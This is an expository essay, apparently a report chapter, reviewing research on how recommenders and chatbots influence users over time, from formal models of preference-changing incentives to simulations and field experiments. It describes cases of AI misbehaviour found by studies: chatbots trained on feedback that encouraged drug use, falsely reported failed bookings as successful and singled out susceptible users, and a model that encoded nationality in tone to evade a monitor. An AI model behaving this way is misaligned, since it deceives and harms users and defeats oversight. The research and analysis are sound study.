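If adapting to people in order to influence them is manipulation, then good teachers and old friends are manipulators. A teacher notices that a pupil is tired, gives her an easier problem, sees how she does and adjusts again. A friend waits until you have had some sleep before telling you that your business plan won't work. Teachers and friends use the same loop as the shop, and often know far more about the person.

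Neither adapting to someone nor persistently redirecting them is manipulative in itself. Google Maps can redirect a driver all day without manipulating her, because she chose the destination and the software only helps her get there.

One difference is openness. The friend could tell you he had waited until morning, and his advice would be just as useful, whereas the shop could hardly tell its customer it had waited until she was lonely. But openness is an imperfect test, because people can be affected by an influence they know about. Mills cites several studies in which nudges worked even when people knew about them, though he knew of no such study of hypernudges.

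The shop may also be unable to tell the customer enough. A general notice that it personalises its messages wouldn't tell her about her low evenings, and a full explanation might be too long to read. A Facebook engineering manager claimed in 2013 that up to 100,000 variables affected the News Feed, and Yeung cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy one encounters would take 244 hours a year. She also cites the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who argues that people can't easily judge the risk of a cumulative harm when they consent to one transaction at a time. The customer might therefore accept every message without knowing what a year of them would do.

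Another difference is whether the person endorses the influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes authentic endorsement of one's new beliefs part of rational persuasion. But endorsing the result isn't enough, because influence can change what a person endorses, as with the user who ends up glad to have lost her friends. It is better to ask whether the person endorses the method, preferably before it has had much effect. A pupil who wants to learn would probably be happy for her teacher to take her tiredness into account. The customer may like her new jumper and still object to how the shop sold it.

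Perhaps the clearest difference is how the influence responds to reasons. If you give your friend a good answer to his doubts about the business, he should change his mind. If the customer tells a decent shop assistant that she is in debt, he will stop trying to sell her things. An app that optimises only for sales would treat her debt as more data, and might switch to messages about discounts. Its designers could add a rule that made it stop, but its objective doesn't require one.

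Teachers and friends don't always pass these tests. A teacher may use flattery to get homework done, and a friend may keep pressing a point long after you have answered it. It doesn't seem absurd to call them manipulative when they do this. Susser and colleagues suggest that manipulation may be a matter of degree, which would allow many good relationships to contain a little of it.

A reviewer can rarely apply any of these tests to a single message. A message could state why it arrived tonight, but its text can't show whether the user endorses the method or whether the system would stop if she gave it a good reason. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, an AI agent tells someone to stand up. It may do so because her vital signs suggest a health risk, or mainly because her insurer requires customers to be active. The instruction is the same in both cases, and its timing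 might be too. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need a case where her health and the insurer's rule conflict, such as a day when she has a fever and should stay in bed.

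## Training over long horizons and the incentive to change preferences

The clothes shop's app took advantage of moods its customer already had. A system trained over a long horizon can also earn more by changing the customer, for instance by getting her into the habit of shopping whenever she feels low.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health led to more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant ends up supporting her fast-food habit. Alice is truly satisfied with this, though it might have horrified her at the start.

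### A model in which preferences can change

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error, making choices more likely if they led to a higher total reward. Researchers usually describe the task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function never changes, which is reasonable for chess but not for a person whose preferences may change over years of using an assistant.

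Carroll and colleagues therefore define a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, which adds the person's *cognitive state*, θ. This covers anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can receive different rewards depending on her cognitive state. An action can change both the outside world and the person, so the model specifies the probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that taking action a in state s with cognitive state θ leads to s′ and θ′.

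A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the paths her cognitive state could take, compared with the *inaction policy*, in which the system always does nothing. Her preferences may change even under the inaction policy. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences her.

The baseline is inaction, and someone has to decide what that means for each product. In a news feed example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Their definition of an incentive for influence also includes side effects. If a system were rewarded only for acting randomly, and random actions happened to change people, the objective would count as creating such an incentive.

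### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing him the content makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his original views. With his original views, Bob rates seeing the content at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates seeing the content at 100 and being left alone at −100.

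Suppose the system maximises *real-time reward*, the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step based on his views at the time. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment.

| Horizon (steps) | Total if the system never shows the content | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
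| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The first exposure reduces the total reward by 100 because Bob rates it according to his original views. Each later one adds 100 because his views have changed. Over two steps the exposures cancel out, and leaving him alone is still better. Over three or more steps, the best policy is to convert him immediately and keep him converted. Nobody told the system to change Bob's mind, and its objective consists only of his sincere ratings.

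Those ten exposures would score a total of −1,000 under Bob's original views, and so would ten steps of being left alone under his converted views. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous* because no policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have.

The original Bob and the converted Bob could keep adjusting their ratings in response to each other without end. One could object that if conversion is really so bad for the original Bob, his ratings must be wrong, and he should rate the first exposure low enough to outweigh everything the system could earn afterwards. But the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point of satisfaction is worth the same to both Bobs, which philosophers and economists dispute.

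Diana's case, which has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, makes the problem harder. She is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After it nudges her anyway, she feels energetic and wants it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy feed, but a formula that uses only the scores and the probabilities of change gives the same result for both. Any reason for treating them differently has to come from something outside the model, such as how the influence works or whether the person would endorse the method.

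### When a long enough horizon makes influence pay

Bob's case is not a quirk of the chosen numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem, their Theorem 1, for cases that meet the following conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and every action has a predictable result.
- The person has only two possible cognitive states, the original θ₀ and a changed θ₁.
- She moves to θ₁ only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach.
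- She can never move back.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step from following policy π forever, starting in state s with cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state immediately after the influence. The theorem applies if there is a policy π and a positive number ε such that

r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the person. In that case, once the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes her. In other words, if the system can get even slightly more reward per step from the changed person than from the original one, influence eventually pays.

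The proof works because changing a preference loses a fixed number of points, while the benefit grows with every step. Converting Bob starts 200 points behind leaving him alone and gains 90 points per step, so it gives a higher total from the third step. If the converted Bob scored each exposure at 11 instead of 100, the gain would be only 1 point per step, and converting him would give a higher total from the 112th step. Someone who opened an app four times a day would reach that step in four weeks.

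The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can change back, but it would if his conversion were permanent. It also doesn't establish how long the horizon has to be, or whether training would find the best policy. And it gives every step equal weight, whereas many systems use a *discount factor*, a fixed fraction that multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. With an unlimited future and Bob's original numbers, converting him gives a higher discounted total reward only if that fraction is above 0.55.

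### Why a short horizon doesn't solve the problem

Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of the horizon. One of them favors a longer horizon, although Theorem 1 might suggest that developers should use the shortest one they can.

The training horizon limits which kinds of influence a system can learn. If teaching someone a complex idea or changing her tastes takes twenty steps, a system that trains over ten can't finish the process and learn that it increases reward. The horizon also determines which kinds are worthwhile, since a system that must give up reward at first needs enough time to recover it, as with Bob. But a short horizon can leave out bad effects of influence that appear only later.

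One constructed example has all three effects. A plan to influence someone loses 10 points in each of its first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the points per step eventually falling below zero. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step.

| Horizon (steps) | Total with influence | Total without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too short to change her | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
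| 16 | 15 | 16 |

The objective creates an incentive for influence only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tested it at 5 steps and again at 16 would find no incentive, and could easily assume there was none in between.

A *myopic system*, which its developers optimise only for the reward of the next step, can change a user for the worse and lose reward by doing so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest headline earns a feed 10 points and clickbait earns 15, but that a user who has fallen for clickbait trusts the feed less, so everything it shows her afterwards earns 8 points fewer. A myopic feed chooses clickbait on the first day because 15 is more than 10. It chooses clickbait again on each later day, when clickbait earns 7 points and an honest headline would earn 2. Over ten days it earns 78 points, while honest headlines would have earned 100. The feed never takes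 the lost trust into account because the resulting loss of reward always falls outside its horizon.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But with a longer horizon, a recommender could also learn to make people addicted, which takes many steps. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

### Eight objectives and how they fail

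If changing the horizon isn't enough, designers could change whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives by working out the best policy for each in a few small examples.

One of these, adapted from Parfit, concerns Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would hate it.

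| Objective | What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Scores from the person's views at each step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | Scores for every step from the views she ends up with | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | Scores for every step from the views she started with | Can lock in her early views; makes Derek a miserable poet |
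| Natural-shifts reward | Scores from the views she would have had at each step under inaction | Still pushes Derek into poetry; gives up on improving her views beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave her preferences to evolve as under inaction | Rules out good influence too; often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The score of the next step | Permits clickbait; makes systems less capable |
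| Privileged reward | Scores from one set of views that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose the views; can still push Derek into poetry |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible version of her rates at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward has some appeal, since people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. But it gives no weight to the person's earlier objections, so a system can satisfy it by changing her until she approves. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate a reply after it has had its effect on them. The chatbot can earn a high rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out information.

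Derek's case shows that initial reward can still give a system a reason to change someone. A life of poetry scores highly under his original ambition, so the assistant encourages him to become a poet and keeps doing so even though he then rates every step at −10. Initial reward can also give a system a reason to prevent change. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one and pull him back if he began to lose interest. Asking him about his preferences again every year might not help, because the system's influence would have preserved them.

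Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence that is clearly beneficial. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. Among those policies, ParetoUD selects one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another. ParetoUD protects Bob from the conspiracy feed, but it also prevents the trainer from ever nudging Diana, because she objects when she is tired.

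These examples prove that each of the eight objectives can fail, but they don't prove that every possible objective must. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people who haven't solved this problem still manage to help friends whose preferences change. They also suggest letting reward functions score changes in preferences. Diana could then approve beforehand of becoming keener on exercise, and Bob could object to becoming a conspiracy theorist, which would separate two cases that the current model treats as identical.

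### What systems have learned in simulations

An incentive to change preferences has little effect if a system never learns to exploit it during training. Most tests of whether systems learn to do this have used simulated users, and the best-known experiments are now several years old.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated a news site in which seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones. How often users visited depended on how much they liked what they saw. The recommender's task was only to predict what each user would click, so it was not explicitly rewarded for planning ahead. They then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster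 and further, and the mix of users changed more quickly.

Some drift was inevitable because the researchers had built it into the simulation. The evidence for a hidden incentive is that recommenders trained with population-based training caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it. This was true only above 60% accuracy, and below that they caused less.

A simpler test showed that a supposedly myopic system can act to increase its future rewards. At each step, the system could "cooperate", which lowered its immediate reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point. A system that ignored future rewards should never cooperate, and under ordinary training the systems didn't. Under population-based training they often did, because copies that happened to cooperate scored better and survived. Even without competition between copies, a standard method called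 Q-learning kept cooperating in three out of five runs, although it was set to ignore future rewards.

The same thing could happen outside a laboratory. If a company compares two myopic recommenders by their revenue over a month and keeps the better one, it selects for anything that raises revenue over that time, including changes in its users. The horizon of the whole system then depends on the company's testing as well as the software's training.

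Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender to maximise clicks over 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. They programmed the simulated users so that seeing content from the opposing side made them more likely to click on content from their own. With a left-wing user, the recommender learned a three-stage plan. It first found out what she liked, then showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked, and finally showed her left-wing articles, which she clicked more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With a centrist, whom it couldn't polarise, it recommended centrist content.

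A reviewer checking the recommendations one at a time would find only ordinary political articles. The middle stage might even look admirable, since the feed was showing a left-wing user the other side. To detect tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans ask whether the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations couldn't change preferences. In this case it would have, because showing her articles she rarely clicked made sense only as a way to change her preferences.

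A simple rule that recommended sources at random for the first ten steps and then stuck to the most-clicked one earned similar rewards. Yet repeated training runs produced the polarising plan. So tampering can emerge even when it offers little advantage over a more harmless policy. But the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, and field experiments are needed to test whether real feeds affect people in this way.

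Chatbots can learn to influence people too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage drug use among users who wanted such encouragement, and to claim that failed travel bookings had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

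When only 2% of the users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. This resembles the shop's rule about low evenings, except that some of the model's messages were plainly harmful in themselves.

Attempts to remove the harmful behaviour sometimes made it subtler. Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in the current weather. A reviewer would find that question much harder to object to than a lie.

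These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the experiment shows that chatbots can learn through training to identify susceptible people, but not that they can learn to change them gradually. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. Their results don't yet show that a longer horizon makes chatbots more manipulative.

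Evidence from newer, commercial chatbots also suggests that short horizons can cause problems. *Position* cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models overly flattering, and attributes the flattery to narrow optimisation for short-term approval. Training can produce such flattery without any plan to change people, because they may reward each flattering reply immediately.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

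One way to discourage harmful long-term plans is to stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) does this through *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each action to maximise r + V, where r is the immediate reward and V is the total reward the system can expect afterwards. MONA replaces V with A, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in the long run. The system can still learn to take useful first steps, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful.

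In Bob's case, ordinary training reinforces the first exposure because large rewards follow it. MONA doesn't count those later rewards towards that step. The first exposure immediately earns 110 points less than doing nothing, so the system has an incentive to convert Bob only if the overseer's approval makes up the difference. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, another exposure earns 200 points more than leaving him alone, and the overseer's disapproval would have to outweigh that gain.

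Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA system chooses an action, it has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for that action, for example by making a bad action look promising to the overseer.

One test of the method was a loan task with two steps, each of which could look harmless. A language model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

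With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, expressed doubts about an English applicant with identical finances, and then based its decisions on the difference in tone. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

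The overseer has to predict consequences rather than observe them. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the decision-maker did with each summary, the hidden signals returned. This restriction also prevents a system from learning brilliant strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend MONA for possible future systems with superhuman abilities, not for the systems of early 2025.

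MONA offers much less protection against drift when the overseer finds each step acceptable. The MONA paper acknowledges that the method can't correct a single action that wrongly earns a high reward, and gives sycophancy as an example. Suppose an overseer slightly prefers a reassuring reply about the quarrel to one that explains the friends' side, and would do so at every point in the conversation. MONA would then train the system to send all sixty reassuring replies. Removing the incentive to plan wouldn't prevent this, because the replies aren't part of a plan.

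The overseer could in principle foresee where the replies were leading and disapprove of the first one, but not if she treats tiny effects as zero. Judging a month of conversation as a single step would make the pattern easier to see, but it would also give training more room to find harmful strategies within that step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

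A designer could instead keep each reply as a separate step but show the overseer the whole conversation up to that point. This is compatible with MONA, because the overseer still wouldn't see what followed from the reply. She could then approve the first reassurance and mark down the sixtieth for repeating the previous fifty-nine.

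## Experiments on feeds and chatbots that lasted weeks

Unlike simulations, field experiments can test whether small influences build up in real people, at least over weeks or months. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a feed or chatbot, let them use it in their ordinary lives, and compare the groups afterwards.

Many of these experiments report effects in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. A shift of 0.1 SD is small. It would move someone in the middle of a population past about 4% of the others.

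### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X offered two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered these posts, hid some of them, and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

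About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so this was effectively two experiments. The researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who didn't, separately for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic one.

| Share of users who | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
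|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that matter most to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

In the table, all the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with a plausible range from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved people by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. About three times as many people took part in the switching-off comparison, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of a clear effect.

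Neither experiment changed party loyalty, well-being or *affective polarisation*, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Opinions about a recent investigation may be easier to change than a party allegiance held for decades. The political effects seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

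The researchers also recorded what each feed contained. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and liberal posts about 3% more likely. It cut posts from news organisations by more than half and increased posts from political activists by about a quarter. A reviewer can't see these changes in proportion by looking at any single post.

### Why switching off did not undo the effect

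Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Following an account takes one tap, and its posts then appear in the chronological feed too.

To test this, the researchers compared the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who then spent seven weeks with the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who did not. The two groups had shown no such difference at the start. A user who then switched the algorithm off would therefore return to a chronological feed that the algorithm had helped to build. She would still see posts from an activist she had followed because of a recommended post, even if her reaction to that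 first post had faded.

But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off had already been using it before the study, some perhaps for years. We can only infer that the effect would persist in newly exposed users by comparing two separate groups, whose members had chosen their original feeds themselves. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics. But people who deliberately chose a chronological feed might differ in some unrecorded respect, such as a desire for control, that also affects how they react to political posts. A group that spent seven weeks with the algorithm and then seven weeks without it would test persistence directly.

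### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

An earlier and much larger study, published by Andrew Guess and colleagues in 2023, tested a chronological feed during the 2020 American election. The researchers worked with Meta to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, moving some to the chronological feed for three months and leaving the others on the algorithmic feed. The change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments on Meta's platforms also found no effect on polarisation when they removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements.

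These results don't show that feed algorithms have no influence on politics, though many people read them that way. The Meta feed experiment only switched an algorithm off, and its participants had already been using algorithmic feeds and kept the friends and pages they had accumulated. Three months without the algorithm didn't change their attitudes, but the algorithm could have changed them years earlier. The comparison on X that switched the algorithm off also found no effect.

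Experiments in which people stopped using Facebook fit this explanation fairly well. Leaving the platform ends a person's exposure to the accounts they follow as well as to the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues note that a 2018 experiment of this kind reduced political polarisation. Another in 2020 reduced reported votes for Trump, though the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

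The asymmetry can explain why the Meta study might have missed an effect, but it doesn't show that one existed. Facebook's algorithm in 2020 may have favoured neither side, and so caused no overall shift that switching it off could reverse. To find out, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for people who had never used it, and few such people remain on Facebook.

### Changing what a feed promotes

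Other experiments kept the algorithmic feed but changed what it favoured. In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. The extension moved posts up or down if they expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Showing fewer hostile posts reduced polarisation by about 2.1 degrees on a "thermometer" that researchers use to measure feelings about the parties from 0 to 100 degrees.

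*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. One algorithm promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another did the same while demoting insults and outrage. The other three added news from reliable outlets, posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, or posts likely to appeal to both sides. A control group kept their normal feeds.

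Together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, even though the algorithms' influence was meant to be benign.

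Taken together, the two studies' results look more like a small effect that levels off than one that keeps growing. If the effect had kept growing at 2.1 degrees every ten days, it would have reached about 25 degrees in four months, but the longer experiment found a change of 1.5 degrees. The comparison is loose because the studies changed feeds in different ways, and Stray and colleagues couldn't alter what people saw on their phones. They think they measured roughly the level at which the effect settles, since users usually take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm.

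YouTube-style recommendations have also had little effect in experiments, though over much shorter periods. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues reported four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site that imitated YouTube. They gave some people politically balanced recommendations and others slanted ones, and found limited effects on opinions about policy. This is good evidence that a brief run of slanted videos doesn't radicalise most viewers, but the experiments were too short to test the worry about *rabbit holes*, which is that people gradually come to want more extreme videos.

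### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is perhaps the most direct test of whether a chatbot's influence accumulates. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

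Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 percentage points, which is more than ten times as much.

The simplest explanation is that people may rarely talk to a chatbot about economic policy. Suppose only one user in ten raised the subject, and the chatbot moved each of them as much as the open conversation would have. The average effect would be 0.036 SD, almost exactly what Velez and colleagues found. But every user hearing dozens of arguments that barely worked could produce the same average, so we can't tell from the average alone which happened. The first explanation would mean the experiment hardly tested accumulation, while the second would be strong evidence against it.

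Persuasion also requires people to take in a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on these two steps, taken from the political scientist John Zaller. People who have agreed to discuss a policy will probably read the arguments, but someone who wants help with a household budget may skip a remark about tax.

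A passing remark can also include very little evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) attributes AI's advantage over champion debaters and professional canvassers to the amount of information it presents. If this is right, cutting an argument into asides removes much of what makes it persuasive. The open conversation also came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of a remark in the first week.

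Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. About a week earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had similarly argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI is now extremely persuasive in studies, but that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside them. Velez and colleagues' experiment is better evidence than this lack of evidence, since a slow change in opinion would be hard to notice without a comparison group.

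The result is less reassuring about the sixty replies on a quarrel, because the covert chatbot opposed what people already believed, on a subject they may not have cared about much. The assistant in the quarrel case supports what the user already suspects, so she has little reason to resist. She also keeps returning to the subject herself, which provides the exposure that the covert chatbot had to wait for.

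### Chatbots, loneliness and dependence

Using a chatbot for months might also change how people live, regardless of what it says about politics. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

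People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start. The researchers didn't randomise the amount of use, so accumulated use may not have caused these differences. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

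The conditions the researchers did randomise had small and inconsistent effects. For the same amount of use, people with a voice chatbot scored about 0.1 lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence than people who typed. But they also spent more time with it, and the advantages of voice shrank or reversed among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but reduced dependence. Average daily use was 5.3 minutes and barely changed over the four weeks, so there was no sign that people gradually wanted more. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots made people more or less lonely overall.

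*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared a single exposure with a month of repeated exposure. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They measured attachment partly by whether people said goodbye to the chatbot, which was twice as likely after a month as after a single exposure. How strongly the chatbot sought a relationship affected goodbyes only in the month-long study, and the effect was largest at a moderate strength.

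An evaluator who ran only the single-exposure study would have missed this effect. But the two exposures were tested in separate studies, so the difference in results may have other causes, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. Saying goodbye is also a weak sign of dependence, since people say it to strangers too.

In a more recent trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services.

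People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people, and the gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks, which is one of the few direct signs in this research of an effect growing with time. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and few of their conversations were about relationships. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had been replacing the small requests that bring people into contact. Some participants said they had started asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues again. A reviewer could approve every reply that supplies a good recipe, but a person who never needs to ask her mother for one again may lose a reason to call. This isn't manipulation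 on most definitions, though it is a harm that could arise from individually harmless exchanges.

The effects are small, and participants knew whether they had given up AI, which could have influenced their answers. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the comparison group dropped out before the last survey of the main study, and more were missing from the follow-up. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded those who depended on it most.

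Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but the size of the drop didn't depend on how much they used it each day. This would make sense if AI gradually replaces social habits over months. But early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, and the researchers couldn't randomise when people first opened an account.

### What might make influence last

| Change | People | Length | What could carry the effect forward | Average effect |
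|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Newly followed accounts | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| X's algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Accounts already followed | None detected |
| Facebook and Instagram algorithms switched off | About 44,000 | 3 months | Existing friends and pages | None detected |
| Five alternative feeds | 9,386 | 6 months | Continued exposure | 0.027 SD less polarised |
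| Covert chatbot arguments | 3,160 | 8 weeks | Repeated arguments | 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side |
| AI assistants blocked | 625 | 2 weeks | Renewed contact with people | 0.10 SD less lonely |

These studies measured different things, so their effect sizes aren't strictly comparable. Still, repeatedly pushing people in one direction seems to do little by itself. The covert chatbot always argued for the same side of the policy with a given user, and the alternative feeds favoured the same kinds of post for months, but both had very small effects.

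The larger effects occurred where people's surroundings changed. On X, the change was in which accounts would supply their future posts, and in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, it was in whom they saw during the day. The effect of a single influence fades, but a change in surroundings can outlast the exchange that caused it because it brings new influences every day. If so, a system that persuades a user to join a group or stop seeing a friend may have more lasting influence than one that only repeats an opinion.

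The user's own participation may matter too. People on X chose whom to follow, and people in the openly persuasive conversation had to engage with the arguments. This fits the foot-in-the-door research, in which carrying out a request had more effect than hearing one. Participation also makes responsibility harder to assign, because a user who followed an activist did so freely, even though she would not have come across him without the algorithm.

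None of these experiments separates the possible causes. X's algorithm simultaneously leaned in one direction, changed people's surroundings and prompted them to act. Researchers could isolate the effect of following accounts by showing two groups the same recommended posts and letting only one group follow the accounts behind them. If opinions in both groups shifted equally and the shifts faded equally, that would suggest that following accounts doesn't make the influence last.

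### What weeks cannot show about years

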